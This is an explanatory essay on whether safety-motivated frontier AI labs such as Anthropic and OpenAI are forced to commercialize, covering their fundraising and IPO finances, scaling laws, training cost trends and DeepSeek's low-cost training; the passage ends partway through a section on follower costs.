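# Does staying at the AI frontier force safety-motivated labs to commercialize?

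## The argument that frontier AI needs commercial money

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reports that the seven founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, left OpenAI in part because they thought it was putting too much emphasis on commercial products over safety. They started Anthropic in 2021. Both organizations now raise money on a scale that very few companies have reached. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes that sum as a record for an initial public offering. SpaceX had raised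 $75 billion in its debut in June.

OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, meaning they train AI models at or near the highest capability available. They are also safety-motivated, meaning each gives reducing the risks of advanced AI as its reason for building it. The usual explanation of why such labs came to depend on Wall Street is the capital argument, which holds that staying at the frontier costs so much that a lab must rely on investors and growing revenue. The labs use this argument to defend themselves, while their critics use it to argue that nobody should expect such labs to put safety first for long.

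### What a frontier lab sells and what it pays for

A frontier lab trains an AI model by having computers adjust its parameters, a very large set of numbers, using enormous amounts of text and other data. It then sells use of the finished model. Some customers pay a monthly subscription for a chat assistant. Others, mostly businesses, connect their own software to the model through a programming interface (an API) and pay by usage. OpenAI has leaned toward individuals, with about 800 million weekly users in late 2025 by Kahn's count, while Anthropic has leaned toward firms, especially those that want help with coding. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls its usage-based pricing a "pay-for-intelligence" model in its prospectus, the disclosure document a company files before selling shares to the public. Five customers supplied about a quarter of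 Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

A lab pays for research, training and inference. Research means finding out what makes a model better, much of it through smaller experiments. Training is the computation that produces the model, and inference is running the finished model to answer users. A lab pays for research and training before it has anything to sell, and that bill is the same whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million do. The inference bill grows with every question the model answers. Ordinary software costs its maker almost nothing for each additional user, so a lab has a heavier burden than most software companies.

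In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 201% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Investors covered the shortfall. By the first half of 2026, computing and infrastructure spending had almost quadrupled to $8.95 billion, but it was only 55% of revenue because revenue had grown much faster.

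News about these companies often cites run-rate revenue, which is easy to misread. It is the revenue of a recent short period, often a month, scaled up to a year. A company that earns $1 billion in December has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it earned much less in earlier months. Kahn reported that Anthropic was on track for a run rate of close to $10 billion at the end of 2025, but its booked revenue for the whole year was $4.59 billion. Even people who follow the industry confuse the two figures. Your AI Reference, for example, gives $10 billion as Anthropic's annual revenue for 2025.

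Cash burn is the cash a company spends beyond what it takes in. It can differ a lot from the loss in the accounts. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from an accounting rule. The company had issued financial instruments that can convert into shares, and the rule counts the rise in their value, which followed the rise in the company's own value, as a loss. The operating loss, from running the business, was $693 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, puts cash flow for the same six months at positive $3.9 billion. A company can have both an operating loss and positive cash flow because some expenses, such as paying staff in shares, use no cash.

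A company's valuation is the price of the whole company implied by its latest share price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, raising the valuation to about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Anthropic received none of that increase, only the approximately $79.4 billion from the sale itself, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A high valuation still matters to a lab because it can raise the same amount of money later by selling a smaller stake.

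### The six premises

Spelled out, the capital argument runs like this:

1. A lab that wants influence over AI safety needs a frontier model.
2. Each new frontier model costs several times as much as the last.
3. Only investors and customers supply sums of that size.
4. They supply them only to labs that grow and stay near the front.
5. So the lab must keep growing and keep scaling up its models.
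6. This pressure shapes the lab's decisions about safety.

The fullest defence of premise 1 is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company expects that many of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level. It adds that some safety methods work only on large models, including its own Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. It also thinks that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of the danger. *The Checklist*, a plan for safety work from inside Anthropic, says the company's safety research relies "in large part on our access to frontier technology".

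In principle, a safety researcher could study a model that another lab had built. Anthropic argues that the work needs an institution that can handle large models, puts safety first, and knows how to get new research into real systems quickly. That is a reason to build models, but less clearly a reason to sell them, and for a while Anthropic did not. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began to release it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

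Premise 2 rests on the scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers make them larger and give them more data and computation. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic wrote that the computation used for the largest models was growing tenfold a year, and that training still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, so budgets had plenty of room to rise. This comparison is awkward for premise 3 because governments paid for both of those machines, which makes public funding of a frontier model at least conceivable. Premise 3 is best read as a claim about who has been willing to pay, and so far most of the money has come from elsewhere. Kahn mentions a Pentagon contract with Anthropic worth $200 million over two years, whereas the company has raised $141.1 billion since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO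 prospectus*.

Premise 4 needs to explain how investors get what they want. The obvious way is by voting, but that gives investors little power at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. A Long-Term Benefit Trust of financially disinterested trustees can elect a majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Investors bought $81.3 billion of shares on those terms.

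Investors can still exert pressure through contracts and the share price. OpenAI reportedly gave investors in two funding rounds the right to claw back tens of billions of dollars if it failed to shed its nonprofit's control in time, according to *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. Prospective buyers' fair value estimates for Anthropic reached up to $2 trillion in early October 2026, but by November some were considering $1.1 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They cut their estimates after a company briefing on its finances and again after technology shares fell. A lab that expects to need more money later has reason to care about such swings, even if its shareholders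 cannot outvote anyone.

The prospectus gives fairly direct evidence for premise 5. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI systems to build better AI systems, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic has also signed contracts for computing capacity years ahead, worth up to $807 billion according to a New York Times tally cited by The Indian Express. Some of those agreements are conditional, but Anthropic would have to keep growing to pay even half of that sum.

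Anthropic comes close to stating premise 6 itself. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek account of the prospectus, the company lists drift from its mission as a risk for shareholders and names competitive pressure and its own rapid growth among the causes. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) quotes a related warning that using AI to speed up research may push capabilities ahead of the company's safety work. Lawyers include in a prospectus any risk that shareholders might later sue over, so a listed risk is poor evidence that the thing is happening.

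### Who uses the argument, and for what

In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) said it would need to invest "billions of dollars" in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and had decided to scale up much faster than its founders had planned. No existing legal structure seemed to suit an organization that wanted to raise capital and keep its mission, so OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company, which limited what investors could earn and sent any profit above the cap to the nonprofit.

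In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI accepted premises 2 and 3 but stopped well short of premise 5. It said that it would focus exclusively on developing new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to create a return only after it had built safe artificial general intelligence (AGI). Until then, it would rely on investors rather than customers for money. In July of that year, OpenAI (2019) announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, which also became its exclusive cloud provider. By October, Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, had described that $1 billion as petty cash compared with what the lab would need.

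Anthropic's version gives more attention to the danger. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it must avoid a situation in which safety research speeds up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that excessive caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers with systems far behind the frontier. It called the choice between them "a balancing act". Both labs use the argument to justify taking commercial money as a means to an end, on the grounds that a lab that refuses it will have no influence over how the technology develops.

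Critics argue from the same premises that only profit-maximizers stay at the frontier. They accept the labs' own reasons why a safety-motivated lab has to be there. But the computing power comes mostly from big technology companies, which answer to their own shareholders. Such a company can hardly justify spending billions on a model that the lab might withhold for safety reasons, when it could fund a less scrupulous lab or build a model in-house. The lab must therefore act as though it were maximizing profit, or its backers will give the computing power to a lab that does. The critics' favourite example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to the staff who wanted to follow, and he was reinstated within days. On this view, a lab's governance structure and voluntary safety policies last only until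 they reduce profits, and people who worry about AI should put their effort into regulation.

The case is most convincing where one company supplies nearly all of a lab's computing, as Microsoft then did for OpenAI. Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google and has data centers on order from a third firm, so no single supplier could do the same to it over a weekend. The critics' argument is also hard to disprove. When a safety structure lasts, they can reply that it has not yet cost enough, so only an expensive safety decision made under pressure would count as evidence against them. They also concede that profit and safety often align, since a reliable model is a better product. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used this as a sales pitch, telling Kahn that "businesses value trust and reliability". That incentive helps with errors and misuse that a customer would notice, but much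 less with dangers to people who are not customers.

A different criticism concerns premise 2. Kahn writes that Amodei in many ways helped create the infrastructure race, because he helped formulate the scaling laws at OpenAI. Anthropic says in its essay that its founding team led the work on GPT-3, the 2020 model that put those laws into practice. Some critics in the AI safety community conclude that these researchers were in effect accelerationists, whatever their intentions. They argue that no other company was ready to spend so heavily on language models at the time, so the people who now cite the cost of the frontier did much to raise it. Nobody can settle whether a rival would soon have done the same. Even if the critics are right about the history, the next model costs just as much, but the argument is weaker as an excuse because the labs can no longer describe the expense as something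 that simply happened to them.

### Three claims of different strength

People who invoke the capital argument often fail to distinguish three claims: that a safety-motivated lab must earn some money from customers (the revenue claim), that it must maximize growth (the growth claim), and that it must compromise on safety (the compromise claim). Premises 1 to 3 come close to establishing the revenue claim. The growth claim also needs premises 4 and 5, and the compromise claim needs all six. One can therefore consistently accept the revenue claim and reject the other two.

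The revenue claim has held up well. OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2022 both tried to run on investors' money alone, and neither continued to do so. Amodei told Kahn that at the start "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money", but in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in about $17 billion. Customers have covered more of the cost than the fundraising headlines suggest. At the end of June 2026 Anthropic held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had spent only about $9 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised. Its booked revenue since the start of 2023 was roughly $21 billion.

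The evidence on whether a frontier lab must keep growing is mixed, and it depends on whether growth means spending or revenue. In late 2025, Anthropic's most optimistic forecast put its computing spending through 2028 at $78 billion, a third of what OpenAI was budgeting, and Amodei was mocking rivals for "setting cash on fire". Investors still valued Anthropic at $965 billion by June 2026, above the $852 billion that OpenAI had reached in March. But Anthropic's revenue was growing extraordinarily fast throughout, and its computing contracts have since grown substantially too. A lab can apparently prosper while spending less than its main rival, but no one has yet shown that a frontier lab can keep its backers if its revenue stagnates.

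The compromise claim is the hardest to test. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and releasing new systems, and said that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure". A promise made on such a day is weak evidence. Better evidence is the prospectus's disclosure, reported by The Indian Express, that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. If the claim is right, a lab cannot make that kind of decision. It was still a fairly mild test for a company whose half-year revenue had grown fourteenfold. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, but he also notes that the company will accept outside evaluators unilaterally and will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

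## Why each new frontier model costs more than the last

The capital argument's second premise is that each frontier model costs several times as much as the last. This may be because better models need far more computation no matter who builds them, or because labs raise the cost for one another by competing for the lead.

### What ten times the computing buys

During its main training, a language model reads text and guesses each next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is a number that measures how bad those guesses are, so a lower loss is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters to see how the loss depends on scale. They found that loss follows a power law in compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training. For a lab that divides its compute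 sensibly between model size and training time, the formula is

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and C₀ is a constant that the researchers fitted to their data, about 310 million petaflop-days. (A petaflop-day is a million billion operations per second, kept up for a day.)

The small exponent is what makes progress expensive. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which removes 11% of it. Another tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, about a million times. To see this in money, suppose that a run of 3,100 petaflop-days costs $10 million and that the price of compute never changes:

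| Cost of the run | Loss | Improvement on the run before |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.778 | – |
| $100 million | 1.585 | 0.193 |
| $1 billion | 1.413 | 0.172 |
| $10 billion | 1.259 | 0.154 |

The last step costs an extra $9 billion and buys less than the first, which cost an extra $90 million.

The law is a pattern in measurements that nobody has derived from first principles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a more general version, L = L∞ + A·C^−α, in which more compute (C) reduces only the part of the loss (L) above a floor, L∞. It describes the formula as a local empirical model because different experiments give different slopes. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their curves but expected one eventually. A lab that pays for the next tenfold increase in compute is therefore betting that a trend from smaller runs will continue.

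But customers buy a model for what it can do, not for its lower loss, and the returns look better on that measure. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared training compute with the length of the tasks a model can complete, within two families of openly released models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It found a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, so multiplying compute multiplied task length. Its theoretical model implies that if compute grows half as fast, task length will also grow half as fast. A blog post by tmychow, *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, fitted a similar trend to Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models and extended it to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as the trend predicted. Both results rest on extrapolation from small families of models,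 but they help explain why labs have kept paying for what looks like a modest gain in the table.

### Where the money goes

Final training runs make up a small part of a lab's compute spending. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports about documents that investors had seen. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference and about $5 billion on research and development. Only about $500 million of the research and development spending went to the final training runs of models that it released or announced, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

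These numbers are uncertain. The documents date from September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter, and Epoch had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over time. The estimate for GPT-4.5 assumes 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low values gives about $130 million, and the high values give about $1.2 billion. Even $1.2 billion would be less than a quarter of the research and development total.

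Final training runs also take a minority of research compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers much smaller than OpenAI that disclosed their research computing bills when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model and falls to about 12% without it. Dollar figures also overstate the amount of computation in experiments, because chips sit idle more often between small runs and failed jobs than during one long run.

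According to Denain and Wu, the rest of the money goes to experiments at various scales, tests of ideas before a lab commits to a big run, models that the lab never releases, and synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. A lab at the frontier has many plausible directions to try and nobody to copy, so it has to pay for the ideas that fail as well as those that work.

Reinforcement learning has also moved part of the cost of a new model from the final training run to the people and experiments behind it. In pretraining, the long first stage, a model learns to predict text. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Until recently this later stage was tiny. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5 of $200 million for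 pretraining and $2 million for everything after it. With techniques that appeared around September 2024, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training could reach about the same performance. But these methods need a lot of testing, as well as problems for the model to practice on. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that progress now depends mainly on how many good virtual environments a lab's engineers can build.

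Staff were already a large part of the cost of developing frontier models. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the full development cost of four models, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost, counting their equity, and electricity for 2% to 6%. OpenAI listed 25 contributors to GPT-3 and 284 to GPT-4.

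The published cost of a training run is a poor measure of what a lab needs to be able to do it. Cottier and colleagues put the final run of GPT-4 at $40 million, an amortized figure that counts only electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. They assumed that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones arrive, so a run of a few months accounts for a small share of the purchase price. Including experiments raises the hardware cost for GPT-4 to $90 million, before salaries. Buying the machines outright would have cost about $800 million. A lab can rent them instead, but then a cloud company has to buy them, and it will want to be sure of getting its money back.

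### How fast the bill has grown

The best historical measurement is also by Cottier and colleagues. They estimated the amortized cost of the final training run for 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The cost grew 2.4 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using cloud rental prices roughly doubled the individual estimates, but the growth rate was similar, at 2.5 times a year. At that pace, a run costs ten times as much after about two and a half years, and they expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost about $500 million. That roughly fits the trend, which, extended from GPT-4, gives about $300 million for mid-2025, or twice that at rental prices.

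Training compute has grown faster than training cost because chips keep delivering more computation per dollar. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts the growth in frontier training compute at 4.8 times a year since 2020. About a third of that growth came from longer training runs. Runs cannot keep getting longer for many more years, because a model that took much more than a year to train would probably be out of date before it was finished.

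The trend for the largest models can mislead, however, because they have often not been the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its training compute. GPT-5 probably used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about a hundred times the compute of the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pretraining to keep to that pattern.

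GPT-5 is an exception to the usual claim that each new frontier model costs more than the last, because its final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. But OpenAI's spending on research and development compute still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably used more total compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. It is also unclear how to divide costs between models when a large model generates training data for a smaller one. The claim holds up better for the yearly cost of staying at the frontier than for the cost of each model.

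Those yearly costs have risen very quickly. OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it rents, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converted it into the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip:

| End of year | OpenAI's capacity | Equivalent in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | about 100,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | about 400,000 |
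| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | about 1.7 million |

OpenAI's cloud bill was about $7 billion in 2024 and reportedly $16 billion in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic's spending reportedly doubled from about $3 billion to $6 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026, which fits the $8.95 billion it later reported for the half-year in its prospectus.

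Only part of this spending goes toward better models. If the 2025 figures are right, OpenAI's spending outside research and development rose nearly fourfold in a year, from about $1.8 billion to about $7 billion, while its research and development spending less than doubled. Most of that other spending is presumably inference, which brings in revenue. The $50 billion figure includes the cost of serving a very large number of customers as well as the cost of reaching the frontier.

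Little public information is now available about final training runs. Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed models (those whose developers keep the parameters private) from after early 2025. No reliable public estimate exists for the training compute of any closed model released in 2026. Epoch predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it did.

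### Technical need or rivalry

The economist John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) helps to separate the two explanations. A sunk cost is money that a company cannot get back by leaving a market, and Sutton divided such costs into two kinds. Technology sets exogenous sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. Every entrant pays roughly the same, so a bigger market has room for more companies. Companies choose how much to spend on endogenous sunk costs, such as advertising, to make customers prefer their product. When the market grows, winning customers is worth more, so each company spends more and competing becomes more expensive. A few companies can then dominate however large the market gets.

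Sutton tested this on twenty food and drink markets in six countries, where the main endogenous cost was advertising. According to Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations* (2000), he later extended the approach to technology. Ellickson (2000), in *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry*, compared supermarkets, which compete by building larger stores with more products, with small grocery stores, which compete mostly on location. Across American cities, the predicted share of the four biggest supermarket chains never fell below about 30%, even in very large markets, while the equivalent share for small groceries fell below 10%. Ellickson also found that high-quality rivals pushed a supermarket to raise its own quality.

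Model development is much like the supermarket case. A lab pays for research and training once, the improvement reaches every customer, and the lab can't recover the money if customers go elsewhere. A larger market for AI makes it worthwhile to spend more on a better model, and each lab's spending raises what the others must spend to match it. The lead a lab buys is also short. Goldstein and Salib argue that the enormous expense comes from being first, and that training an equally good model six months later is cheap, a claim DeepSeek made famous. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Epoch concludes that a lab would struggle to keep an advantage without improving its model.

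Competition may not always make the next training run larger. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 to be worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and saw this as "a big disaster". Epoch thinks that for GPT-5, OpenAI then scaled up the later stages of training on a smaller model because a bigger one would have taken too long. If this outside reading of OpenAI's motives is right, competition led OpenAI to look for the quickest improvement, which happened to need a smaller final run and more experiments.

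The case for technical need starts from the fact that even a lab with no rivals would want better models. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) analyzes such a lab, a monopolist that chooses how large a model to train. Its result depends on the assumption that each improvement in quality adds less to what customers will pay than the one before. The paper treats this as the normal case for a technology, but allows that someone who expects exceptionally transformative models might assume the opposite. It also leaves out the possibility that better models will speed up the development of their successors, which Anthropic is betting on with its plan to "close the loop". If that bet is sound, even a lab without competitors would have a strong reason to keep scaling. If returns diminish in the ordinary way, a monopolist would stop at some point, and spending beyond that point would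 come from rivalry.

Both explanations are probably partly right, though no lab has been free of rivals for long enough to test this. Technology determines how much each increase in capability costs, while rivalry largely determines how soon a lab has to make it. Better methods lower that cost every year, by a factor of about 3.5 according to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, so a lab that could wait would pay much less for the same model.

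Anthropic's record suggests that a lab can spend somewhat less than a leading rival and still compete. Its cloud bill in 2024 and 2025 was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's, yet it was competitive enough on coding to worry OpenAI. Part of the difference in cloud spending must come from ChatGPT having many more users, so the difference in research spending was probably smaller.

Whether the cost comes from technical needs or from rivalry makes little difference to a single lab, since it cannot make its rivals spend less, but it matters a great deal to labs acting together. An agreement to slow down would only postpone purely technical costs, but if much of the cost comes from rivalry, it would make staying at the frontier cheaper for everyone. This gives a financial reason, alongside the safety one, for Anthropic's position that it will slow development only if the rest of the industry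 does.

### Whether the growth will slow

Several forecasters expect spending on compute to grow more slowly within a few years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Continued fourfold growth would require the world's AI capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

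Construction time also limits scaling. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a lab's stock of compute adds about a year between planning the capacity and having it. That would push the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. A lab could still enlarge its training runs for a while by giving them a bigger share of its compute. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast on a web forum, expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, around when labs also run out of natural training text.

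Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of reinforcement learning. While reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the budget, a lab could do ten times more of it with little effect on the total cost. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he estimated in February 2026 that about one more tenfold increase was possible before its cost matched that of pretraining. After that, each tenfold increase multiplies a large part of the total cost. He expected only a slight slowdown in 2026, and thought that scaling might matter about half as much from then on. He left open the possibility that someone would find a new kind of training to scale.

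Slower growth would not necessarily make the frontier affordable. Epoch notes that a lab with a flat budget can still add to its stock of chips for years, so a lab that keeps spending $50 billion a year would keep pulling ahead of one that cannot. Scarcity can also raise prices. In May 2026, Epoch reported that rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% so far that year, and it named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause.

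## Whether cheap training, as at DeepSeek, removes the need for capital

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese lab founded and funded by the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng, released V3 and put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. DeepSeek described its performance as comparable to that of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models American labs sold. If a few million dollars is enough to train a model like that, the capital argument's second premise looks false, and a safety-motivated lab could reach the frontier without Wall Street's money.

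### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the cost:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
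| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is an estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for the same hours. DeepSeek wrote that the total excludes its earlier research and its trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, told the US House science committee that this meant hundreds of experiments. He also said the figure excluded post-training, but the table does include a small entry for it, of 5,000 chip-hours. That entry presumably doesn't cover the development of the DeepSeek R1 model from which V3 learned to reason during post-training.

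Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with similar or worse results, took 30.84 million chip-hours, eleven times as many as DeepSeek's V3, and used better chips, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Much of DeepSeek's gain came from an architecture called mixture-of-experts, which divides much of the model into many small groups of parameters. For each token, a quick calculation picks the few groups best suited to it, so V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time than the 16-bit numbers that labs more often use.

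DeepSeek's cheap training is consistent with the scaling laws. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to a model of V3's design and gets about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. American labs can also do cheap final runs. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss, which OpenAI released for anyone to download in 2025. That comes to about $4.2 million at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, while OpenAI expected to spend about $9 billion on research and development computing that year.

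In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by further training V3 in step-by-step reasoning. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on some tests. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that the extra training cost about $294,000. That is plausible, because MiniMax reported spending $530,000 on the equivalent stage for its M1 model, using 512 chips for three weeks. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting the company's value by nearly $600 billion. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) says that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 had challenged assumptions about the resources that frontier AI needs.

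DeepSeek had far more hardware than V3's final training run used. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei (2025) estimated that these cost around $1 billion, though he warned that outsiders could not be sure how many chips DeepSeek had. If the 50,000 figure is right, V3's final run used about 4% of DeepSeek's chips. DeepSeek did not need outside investors at that stage because its founder was rich, but few safety-motivated labs have a founder who can buy $1 billion of chips.

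### Amodei's reply

Amodei argued that DeepSeek's V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend of falling training costs. Labs constantly find ways to get the same result from less computing, and he guessed that these improvements, together with better hardware, were cutting the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year. By the time DeepSeek trained V3, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should therefore have cost three or four times less to train than Sonnet did. He judged V3 to be somewhat worse than Sonnet, which accounted for about another factor of two. A model like V3 could therefore cost about eight times less than Sonnet and still be on trend.

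Amodei said that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $30 million, V3 was five times cheaper, and if it means $50 million, nine times. Either way, his conclusion that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve" holds up, at least for the final run. He had an obvious interest in that conclusion, since his company was raising billions to train larger models, but the scaling formulas also support it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noticed that Amodei leaves out a significant difference, which is that DeepSeek let anyone download its models, while neither Anthropic nor OpenAI did so with theirs at the time.

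Amodei wrote in the essay that labs spend all the savings from cheaper training on smarter models, limited only by how much money they have. Economists would call this very elastic demand, meaning that when a unit of capability gets cheaper, labs buy so much more of it that their total bill goes up. OpenAI's spending since then supports him. Its computing budget for 2026, set well after every lab had read DeepSeek's paper, is about seven times its bill for 2024.

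Amodei was less convincing about the followers. He thought R1 had appeared at a "crossover point", when reasoning training was so new that several companies could do it well for little money, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone scaled up. But in May 2026, sixteen months later, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only about four months behind the best closed ones. That estimate does not show whether the followers were still spending little.

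### What a follower pays

Estimates of how fast the cost of a fixed capability falls vary widely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models. They then assumed that

C = k·log F + b

where C is the capability score, F is the training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Once they had k, they could measure how fast b was rising. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 6 times a year.

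The uncertainty is very large, and most of it comes from k. If extra compute helps only a little, better methods must explain more of the progress. The Llama 2 models imply an annual fall by a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models imply a factor of 20. Across all three generations, the factor ranges from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

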